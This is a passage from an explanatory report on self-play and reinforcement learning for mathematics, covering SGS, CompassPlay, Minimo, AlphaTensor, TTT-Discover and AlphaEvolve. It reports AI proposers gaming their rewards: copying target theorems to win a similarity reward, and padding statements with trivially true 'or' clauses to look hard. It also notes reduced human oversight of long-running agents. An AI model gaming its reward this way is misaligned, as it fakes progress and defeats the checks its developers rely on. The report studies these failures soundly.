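Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of SGS removed or changed:

| Change | Result on the targets | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer doesn't see the targets, and there is no guide | No better than reinforcement learning alone | Its problems were hard enough but irrelevant |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5%, compared with 67.1% | Its problems became long and convoluted |
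| No guide, and the proposer isn't trained | Better than reinforcement learning alone, but worse than the version above | The solver soon mastered its problems |
| The solver trains with CISPO, a relative of GRPO | About the same ceiling as CISPO alone | The solver's attempts lost their variety |

Showing the proposer the targets made the largest difference. Without them, the proposer wrote many problems that were difficult for the solver but didn't help it solve more targets. This matches the result with star-shaped puzzles, where some easier problems didn't help the model solve the hard ones.

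The guide had a smaller effect on the score. Its advantage of 1.6 points is not much more than the uncertainty in the fitted ceilings, which Bailey and colleagues put at 1.1%. But the version without the guide was behind throughout training, and its problems clearly deteriorated. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to produce many more problems that, judged by difficulty, the solver could learn from. More than 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

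Such statements can be hard without containing much mathematics. For example, the invented theorem "n² + 1 is prime, or 7 divides n, or n < n + 1" is true because its last part is always true, and the only difficulty is noticing which part to prove. A proposer can make a statement as difficult as its reward requires by using longer and messier parts.

Bailey and colleagues give an example with a target about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the full system was proposing a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths. This is a useful step because a proof of the target has to deal with such cases. The version without the guide had produced a complicated set of alternatives.

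Keeping the proposer fixed avoids this deterioration. AlphaProof also used a fixed generator when it trained on a single hard problem. But in this experiment, the supply of useful problems shrank as the solver improved, and the system gradually turned into ordinary reinforcement learning.

With CISPO, the last change in the table, the solver's entropy collapsed. The solver's attempts at each problem became so alike that it solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer earned too little reward to learn from. With the original training method, the solver kept its attempts varied, and Bailey and colleagues think a steady supply of new problems helped.

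### Who guides the guide?

The "self-guided" method still involved some human work. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, looked for flaws and instructed the guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws. The scoring rules therefore contain human judgements about what makes a good problem, and the penalty for long "or" statements probably came from this process. They also trained the guide to give its scores in the right format, using 2,048 examples from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini.

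The targets also came from people. They were existing problems, translated into Lean by machine. Every statement the proposer writes is meant to help with one of these targets, so people decided in advance what the system was trying to learn.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a guide that never learns will be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to recognise problems that soon led to a solved target. Some evidence suggests this could work. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver trained on more of a target's practice problems as it got closer to solving that target. But the solver was also getting better at everything else, so this doesn't show that the practice problems were responsible.

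### Rewarding usefulness directly

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure how useful a problem is, using the same 3,323 targets. It rewards the proposer when training on a proof of the new problem would change the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a reference proof. In these experiments, the proposer saw a target that the solver had already solved, and the reference was the solver's own proof of that target.

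The easiest way to match a proof is to copy the theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies of the target the proposer had been shown. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% differed from the target only in names or spacing. Copying almost disappeared after the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how different the wording was.

This correction to the reward seems to have sped up learning. The system solved as many targets in 93 rounds as the version rewarded only for difficulty did in 150, and used 40% less computing time. After 150 rounds it had solved 2,031 targets, only 21 more than the difficulty-only version, and with one run of each, that gap could easily be chance.

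Better rewards may not be enough. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out faulty programming problems prevented collapse under every reward they tried. But even stable runs levelled off as the proposer produced fewer new ideas. In formal mathematics, Lean already rejects faulty statements and proofs, but the proposer without a guide still deteriorated.

### Conditions for continued growth

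Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when this kind of training could go on indefinitely. They model all theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked if any prover of a given type would have a similar chance of proving either. The proposer moves at random from theorems the solver knows to their neighbours, and the solver trains on the theorems the proposer reaches. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the network is well enough connected and the solver makes few enough errors on its current training problems.

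However, the number of theorems is a poor measure of progress, since they could all be increasingly long sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. Six theorems from two areas of mathematics would usually score higher on this measure than six from one. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that favours such variety, but they haven't tested it on a real prover.

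Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, shows how fragile the growth can be if the solver may forget anything it isn't currently practising. The proof uses a branching network in which L links separate each branching point from the next. A proposer that moves at random turns back as often as it goes forward, so it takes about L² steps to get from one branching point to the next. One that remembers the previous problem, and never returns to it, takes L steps. The second proposer guarantees growth as long as the solver's error rate stays below

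1 − 2^(−1/L)

which is 6.7% when L is 10. For the random proposer on the same network, any error rate above 0.17% can be enough to stop growth.

Jiang proves that a similar weakness affects any proposer that relies only on nearby problems and how often the solver succeeds on them, including proposers that use simplified versions of the scoring rules in STP and Absolute Zero. The result is for the worst possible solver on an artificial network, and real solvers may forget much less. In SGS, the solver kept practising all the targets, and the share it could solve in eight fresh attempts rose steadily. But both the theory and the experiments indicate that a proposer needs more than difficulty to choose a useful direction, and in SGS it was guided by problems that people had written.

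## Can a system start from nothing, as AlphaZero did?

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, but nearly every language model in the previous sections began with pretraining on human text. Even the provers that wrote their own problems had first trained on a lot of human mathematics. Some researchers think systems will go further with much less human data, or none, while others think this data makes the rest of training possible. Researchers have tried training without it in two small experiments.

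### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Silver was a lead researcher on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that the supply of useful human data is running out. Only high-quality data can improve a strong model, and developers have already used most of it or soon will. Any fixed method of generating synthetic data would also fall behind as the model improved. Experience doesn't have this problem, because a stronger agent generates more advanced experience, as AlphaZero did when it played better games against itself.

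They also think that human judgement limits what a system can discover. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, a system trained on the ratings can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a better cake. It could learn this from people who eat the cakes and report how they taste. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward *grounded*, because it measures the consequences of an action. A fitness assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. Users would still choose the goal, and their feedback could correct a badly chosen measure.

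A system that only imitates human reasoning may inherit its mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have explained them with Newton's physics. People moved beyond these views by testing ideas against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

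These are good reasons to add experience, but they give less support for removing human data altogether. The essay's examples of the new approach, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, both started from human material. According to the essay, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which allows for starting with human data. They also point out that although a dog learns entirely from experience, that experience includes interacting with people.

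They acknowledge some added risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursued a goal over months, and an agent that didn't reason in human terms could be harder to understand. But real experiments take time, which might slow self-improvement.

### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. The company takes a stronger position than the essay. In a job listing titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, it says it is building a "superlearner" that will discover knowledge through its own experience, without relying on human-generated data. The job title suggests that at least some of this experience will come from simulated worlds.

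The company has plenty of money to try this. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. The new cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied cycles in games, and Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. None of this is evidence that the approach works. AlphaStar, which Silver and three of the cofounders worked on, started by imitating human games.

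### What human text contributes

The main argument for keeping human text is that it makes search feasible. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, with 20 options at each step. A prover that chooses at random will find that proof about once in 10²⁶ attempts. If learning from human proofs has raised the probability of each correct step to one half, the prover will find it about once in a million attempts. Only the second prover succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work, whereas in Go even random play produces winners.

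Human writing also contains theorems and definitions that shorten long arguments. A mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line, but a prover that has only the axioms must prove it again each time or learn that it is worth storing. Without the definition of a prime number, many statements about whole numbers would be too long to find or use.

Silver and Sutton's history of the field supports part of this case. Before large language models, reinforcement learning mastered games and other simulated tasks with clear rewards, but it didn't carry over to open-ended problems. Models trained on human text could handle a far wider range of tasks, and their prior knowledge reduced the need for exploration. Silver and Sutton expect new agents that operate computers to combine this breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself, but the agents they cite are pretrained language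 models.

Human data can't be strictly necessary, since the first mathematicians had no textbooks. But they could observe the world, and their successors took thousands of years to develop modern mathematics. The practical question is how much computation a system would need to replace what people have already written down.

### A world larger than any simulator

Sutton has a different objection to replacing human data with artificial data. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company aiming to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation.

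For example, a robot might train in a simulated kitchen where the floor is always dry. More training would make it better at moving around that kitchen, but wouldn't teach it about wet floors. Someone could add wet floors to the simulator, but it would still leave out other parts of the real world.

The objection is weak in Go or formal proof, where the system has the exact rules. It is much stronger in robotics, medicine and most of science. It also isn't an argument for going back to human text, since Sutton wants agents to learn directly from the world. If Ineffable does rely heavily on simulated worlds, he and Silver may now disagree about where experience should come from, even though they wrote the essay together.

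### Mathematics from the axioms alone

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tested whether a system could start from nothing in mathematics. Their system, Minimo, began with a randomly initialised network of about 8.45 million parameters and the axioms of one subject. They ran it separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic and group theory. It had no human proofs or theorems to learn from, so it had to write its own conjectures.

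A network with random weights would almost never write a meaningful statement, so Poesia and colleagues added a program that works out which symbols could come next in a valid statement. The network chooses only among those. The proof environment, Peano, similarly lists every permitted step, so the network never has to write one. These two devices partly replace the pretraining that other provers use.

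Each of the five rounds went like this:

1. The network wrote 200 conjectures.
2. It tried to prove each one with a Monte Carlo tree search of up to 1,000 expansions, acting as both policy and value function.
3. The system rated each proved statement by how unlikely its proof was under the current policy. It labelled the hardest 10% "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. The network trained on the proofs and on the labelled statements, so that it could aim for hard but provable conjectures in the next round.

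At first, the network proved only 10–20% of its conjectures, which gave it little to learn from. Minimo therefore also learned from failed searches. In arithmetic, it might conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0 and, while failing to prove it, derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then trained on the proof of 2 + 1 = 3 as though that had been the goal. A single search could yield hundreds of new true statements. Without this technique, known as *hindsight relabelling*, training tended to collapse into easy conjectures, which in arithmetic were often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions attached.

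With it, the conjectures became harder and the proofs longer:

| Subject | Average steps per proof, first and last round | Longest proof, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67, 5.00 | 4, 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75, 4.21 | 5, 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36, 3.35 | 4, 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested it on basic laws of logic from a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces people to Lean. Some of the levels are very easy, such as x·y + z = x·y + z. But only the final arithmetic network proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human version.

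Minimo made real progress from axioms alone, but it remained a long way from new mathematics. Scale may be part of the reason, since each run took only 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor. However, the gains were already shrinking in the last rounds, and Poesia and colleagues identify a deeper limit. Minimo never added the theorems it proved to its library, so every proof had to start from the axioms, and proofs can be exponentially longer without lemmas.

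The network therefore made conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves others unchanged, the conjecture that needed the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This resembles the convoluted statements the SGS proposer wrote without its guide. Letting the library grow would help, but it would also give the search more steps to consider. The system would then have to learn which theorems to keep and which were relevant to a given proof, and human mathematics already supplies much of that knowledge.

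### Pretraining on generated programs

Minimo's network learned about one small subject at a time. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Cowsik and colleagues tried to replace general pretraining. They used two networks that started out random. The generator wrote programs in a very simple language, and the learner predicted the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

The language has eight instructions, which move along a row of cells, change the number in a cell, repeat a set of instructions, and read or print a number. Given enough time and memory, it can express any computation. A short program might set a cell to 1, then repeatedly print it and add 2, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Any string of instructions will run, so even a random generator produces usable programs.

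The difficult part is rewarding the generator for useful programs. Rewarding it for output that the learner finds hard to predict would encourage random noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead looked at how the learner's weights had changed in the second half of training so far. Leaving out a scaling factor for each weight, the reward is

r = |g · (θ_past − θ_now)|

where θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_past is its weights halfway through training so far, and g is the gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the learner's error on the new output. The reward is high when the new output would change the learner a lot, along the same lines as its recent learning.

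Suppose the learner has only two weights, and θ_past − θ_now is (3, 1). The invented gradients below show how the reward works:

| Program's output | Gradient g | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random noise | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| An extension of a pattern it is learning | (2, 1) | 7 |

In a real network noise will rarely earn exactly zero, but its effects shouldn't line up consistently with what the learner has been learning.

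Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on. They measured its error in bits per byte, for which guessing every byte with equal probability scores 8 and lower is better. These are the results for learners with 1 million parameters:

| Test data | Self-play | Self-play with the rewards shuffled | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
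| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Audio | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |

Random programs are written in the same language, so access to every possible computation isn't enough. The generator has to find the small share of programs that teach something. Shuffling the rewards among programs made the results worse on all four kinds of data, which shows that the reward helps the generator find them.

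### Improvement with more computation

Across larger models and longer runs, the error L fell with the amount of computation C according to a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here E is the floor that the error approaches, A sets the scale and α sets how fast the error falls. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the error above the floor. The reduction was 28% for one encoding of the images and 45% for 8-bit audio. Random programs improved much more slowly.

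These exponents are similar to those for models trained directly on natural data, and often higher. Similar exponents don't show that the self-play models are as good, because their error may be levelling off at a much higher value. Training on artificial grammars designed by people gave better results than self-play on text and computer code, but worse results on images, music and audio.

The generator also found programs that print familiar mathematical sequences. Geometric sequences had appeared by round 256, and Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic ones by round 512. A sample of 164 million random programs included some that print arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that print the other four kinds. At the same number of programs per round, random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of them.

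This is good evidence that the generator searches efficiently, but the sequences weren't new, and the researchers had chosen which kinds to look for. They had also made some of them easier to find by adding ten shortcuts to the language, based on patterns common in human-written programs. One adds a cell's number to each of the next two cells, which is most of what a Fibonacci program needs. Another triples a number, which is the step that produces the example geometric sequence, 1, 3, 9, 27. The random programs could use the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't explain the generator's advantage, but they are still a human input.

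Natural data had some influence too. The team picked its reward after trying several at small scale, and it used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the results on images and audio are somewhat cleaner than those on text. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at the size of a useful language model.

### Structure from computation, facts from the world

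Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement with their distinction between general patterns, which they call *universal structure*, and contingent information about a particular world or dataset. They propose that the error follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has received, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants, with different values from those in the previous formula. Training on natural data increases both D_c and D_u, whereas self-play increases only D_u. The term with D_c therefore stays the same however long self-play continues, which raises the floor.

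Self-play improved about as steeply as ordinary training, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from additional natural data. The formula is an assumption that fits the results, and the experiments don't measure the two quantities separately. The balance may also change in larger models, because they can store many more facts.

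A further experiment tested whether self-play is still useful when natural data is available. The researchers trained a 24.4-million-parameter network on natural data, starting from either random weights or weights produced by self-play. Starting from the self-play weights reduced the training needed to converge from 496 million to 320 million tokens for audio, and from 588 million to 421 million for images. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play, and the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

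## What has reinforcement learning found when trained on a single mathematical problem?

Minimo had to learn a whole subject from random weights, and it got no further than elementary theorems. Starting from random weights has worked much better on narrower tasks, where researchers turned one mathematical problem into a game and trained a system on that game alone. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices.

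### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose A and B are 2×2 matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, numbered along the top row and then the bottom row. The entries of their product C are

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

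| Multiplication | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | Added to c₁ and c₄ |
| m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | Added to c₃, subtracted from c₄ |
| m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) | Added to c₂ and c₄ |
| m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁) | Added to c₁ and c₃ |
| m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | Added to c₂, subtracted from c₁ |
| m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | Added to c₄ |
| m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | Added to c₁ |

For example, c₂ = m₃ + m₅ = a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄, and the two middle terms cancel.

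Strassen's method needs more additions, but the matrix entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them. If a program also uses the method inside every block, the work for N×N matrices grows as N^2.81 instead of N³. In general, a method that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of log R / log n. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications.

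### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe the game. It starts from a three-dimensional array, or tensor. For 2×2 matrices the array has 4×4×4 entries, with a 1 at position (i, j, k) if aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ and a 0 everywhere else, so it contains eight 1s. Each turn goes like this:

1. The player chooses three lists of four numbers, u, v and w.
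2. The program subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from every entry of the array.
3. The player receives a reward of −1.

The game ends when every entry is 0. If the player runs out of moves first, it receives a further penalty based on an upper limit on how many moves the remaining array would need.

Each move corresponds to one multiplication. The lists u and v determine which entries of A and B to combine before multiplying, and w determines where the result goes. Any sequence of moves that clears the array is therefore a correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications.

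The standard method removes one 1 per move, so it takes eight moves. Strassen's m₃ corresponds to u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). As a first move, it clears one of the 1s but creates three new non-zero entries, leaving ten where a standard move would leave seven. A player who always cleared as many entries as possible would never try it, so it helps to look ahead.

AlphaTensor used a neural network and tree search, as AlphaZero did, with several changes:

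- Most sizes of interest allow more than a trillion moves, so the network suggests a sample of moves for the search to consider.
- The network predicts a range of possible final scores, and the search uses the optimistic end of that range. There is no opponent and no luck, and only the best game matters.
- Clearing a given array is hard, but it is easy to make an array by choosing random moves and adding them up. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million such puzzles with known solutions. Training on both these and the system's own games worked much better than training on either alone.
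- The same multiplication problem can take many equivalent forms. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of them, because a short solution to any one converts into a solution to the original.

One network learned all the sizes up to 5×5 in about a week of training. It learned without human algorithms, but people designed the game, supplied the equivalent forms and limited the numbers a move could contain, for instance to whole numbers from −2 to 2.

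### New schemes, and better ones since

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and matched or beat the best known result for every size it tried. Its most famous result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes with 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, when people had known only one.

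These discoveries were new, but later work has shown that they didn't require learning. Within months, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) introduced a random search that moves from one correct scheme to another. If a scheme calculates pq and pr, it can replace pr with p(r − q) and add pq wherever it used pr. This changes the scheme without adding a multiplication. After many such steps, a factor may become zero, so its multiplication is no longer needed.

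For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, this search at first reduced the number of multiplications to 95 when it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme, but only to 97 when it started from the standard method. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) then reached 94 from the standard method, using a single processor thread. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) reduced the number to 93 by considering only symmetrical schemes.

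In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) used a graphics processor to repeat AlphaTensor's best-known discovery, a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. They started ten searches from the standard method, and all ten found a 47-multiplication scheme, in 40 seconds on average. They had the advantage of knowing that 47 was possible, and they tuned their search for each matrix size. They also set a new record of 245 multiplications for 7×7 matrices modulo 2.

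AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme doesn't work in ordinary arithmetic, where the best known number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices is 48. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve found the first such scheme in 2025, using complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* notes that a 1968 trick by Shmuel Winograd also needs only 48, but this trick relies on xy being equal to yx. That is true of numbers but not of blocks, so the trick can't be repeated inside each block as Strassen's can.

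Applied repeatedly, the modulo-2 scheme gives an exponent of 2.778. Other methods do better for enormous matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The Lean version of the proof covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but don't divide. Other researchers have reproduced half of the result, that the exponent is at most 9/4. These results don't settle how few multiplications a 4×4 product needs.

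### Searching for counterexamples

A year before AlphaTensor, in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used a simpler form of reinforcement learning to disprove conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. A network builds a graph by deciding, for each pair of points in turn, whether to join them. The program scores the graph only when it is finished. It generates many graphs, trains the network to imitate the choices behind the best ones, and repeats.

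One of the conjectures was that every connected graph with n points satisfies

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which points are joined, and μ is the largest number of lines that have no points in common. The reward can be the right side minus the left, so a positive score means a counterexample. A star, with one hub joined to all the other points, scores exactly 0. Now take 19 points, with two hubs that each have eight points of their own and share one more. Every line touches a hub, so μ is 2, and λ works out at √10. The left side is about 5.16 and the right side about 5.24, so the conjecture is false.

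*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) notes that Wagner's network quickly learned that tree-like graphs do best. Wagner gave the program no prior knowledge about the problems. The same method disproved several other published conjectures, though none was among the most famous in the field. In one case described in *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I* (2024), the program didn't find a counterexample but came close enough to suggest what one should look like.

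### Training a language model on one open problem

AlphaTensor and Wagner's program each needed a game designed for the problem. A language model can instead write a program that constructs a solution, so the same method can work on many problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a single open problem while the model is trying to solve it.

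The runs used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step and cost about $500. In each attempt at a mathematical problem, the model received an earlier solution, reasoned about it, and wrote a program to improve it or build a new one. The program could run for up to ten minutes, and the quality of its result determined the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, because people will use the trained model again and again. Here the model is only a means of finding one record-breaking solution, and it doesn't matter if most attempts are poor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximise

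log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Each attempt's advantage is e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR), minus 1, apart from a penalty for drift. Suppose three attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and β is 10:

| Reward | Advantage when maximising the average (GRPO) | Advantage in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.99 |
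| 0.9 | +0.46 | −0.20 |
| 1.0 | +0.93 | +1.18 |

Under GRPO, the model learns to repeat the attempt that scored 0.9, whereas TTT-Discover makes that attempt slightly less likely and reinforces only the best one. A large β makes training unstable at first, while a small β has too little effect later, when the differences between attempts are tiny. The method therefore adjusts β during training.

To choose which earlier solution to start from, the method uses a formula much like the one in AlphaZero's search. But it scores each solution by the best result that has come from it, while AlphaZero used the average.

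### Which records it improved

One of the problems is Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that, when you subtract every member of the first group from every member of the second, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference 2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives no difference more than once. As n grows, the smallest achievable count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. Any way of splitting large sets gives an upper bound on this constant.

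The first autocorrelation problem is similar. Two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length ½, and the goal is to choose that distribution so that the highest peak in the distribution of their sum is as low as possible. The second problem is to maximize a related ratio.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 attempts without training | TTT-Discover |
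|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set records on the first two problems but not the third. It only matched the best known results on a problem about packing circles into a square. The minimum overlap record is also partly due to the model itself, since the same number of attempts without training beat the previous record.

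The researchers tested what training added on an engineering problem, writing a fast program for a graphics processor:

| Version | Running time of the best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Training to maximise the average reward | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |
| Full method, but always starting from scratch | 5,274 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. Training for the average reward added very little to that, but training for the best result let the method beat the human record. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each version has only one reported result, on a single problem.

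The mathematical records were soon beaten. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists slightly better bounds from the company Together AI, 0.380871 for minimum overlap and 1.502862 for the first autocorrelation problem. Training on the task's reward alone, as TTT-Discover does, also makes the model's programs less varied. *CURIO* (2026) addresses this by adding a reward for curiosity, and its programs stayed more varied than TTT-Discover's throughout training on the two problems where it compares them.

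### AlphaEvolve's fixed model

AlphaEvolve also has a language model write programs that construct solutions, but it never trains the model. It stores past programs with their scores and uses rules inspired by evolution to choose which to put in the next prompt. The model can then modify or combine them. Everything the system learns about a problem is in the stored programs. Dean counts AlphaTensor, but not AlphaEvolve, among AlphaGo's descendants.

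AlphaEvolve still has a better result than TTT-Discover in the table for the second autocorrelation problem, so training the model isn't always an advantage. The two systems are hard to compare directly because AlphaEvolve used different models, from Google's Gemini family, and people suggested some of the optimisation methods it tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran an open version of AlphaEvolve with their own model. It did worse than TTT-Discover on all three problems, but its prompts were so long that many attempts ran out of room before finishing.

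### Why most theorems don't fit

All these problems ask for an object, such as a multiplication scheme, a graph or a function, that a program can score with little computation. A near miss also scores better than a bad attempt. A scheme with 50 multiplications sets no record, but it scores better than one with 60, and a learner can build on it. A proof checker, however, rejects an almost correct proof just as it rejects a bad one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method can't yet handle rewards that are only right or wrong. AlphaProof dealt with this by training on easier variants of the theorem at test time.

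Most theorems also make a claim about infinitely many objects, so no single example can prove them. If Wagner's conjecture about λ and μ had been true, his program could have searched forever without proving it. Failing to find a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic doesn't prove that 48 is the minimum. According to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), the best proved lower bound is only 34.

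People can sometimes turn a set of examples into a theorem. AlphaTensor also searched for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. It found efficient schemes for matrices from 3×3 to 6×6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these schemes, extended it to every size n, and proved that it works. The resulting algorithm needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, which for large n is about half as many as the previous best.

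## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show about language models?

AlphaTensor and TTT-Discover worked on problems whose solutions a program can score. In 2026, general-purpose language models went much further by proving theorems for which no such score exists, including answers to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. Unlike AlphaZero, these models started from human writing. It is much less clear what the rest of their training added.

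### Points exactly one unit apart

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A row of points with spacing 1 gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, then going three steps across and four steps up covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids have more of these coincidences:

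| Grid spacing | Points at distance 1 from a point in the middle | Pairs among n points, for a large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | About 2n |
| 1/5 | 12 | About 6n |
| 1/65 | 36 | About 18n |
| 1/1105 | 108 | About 54n |

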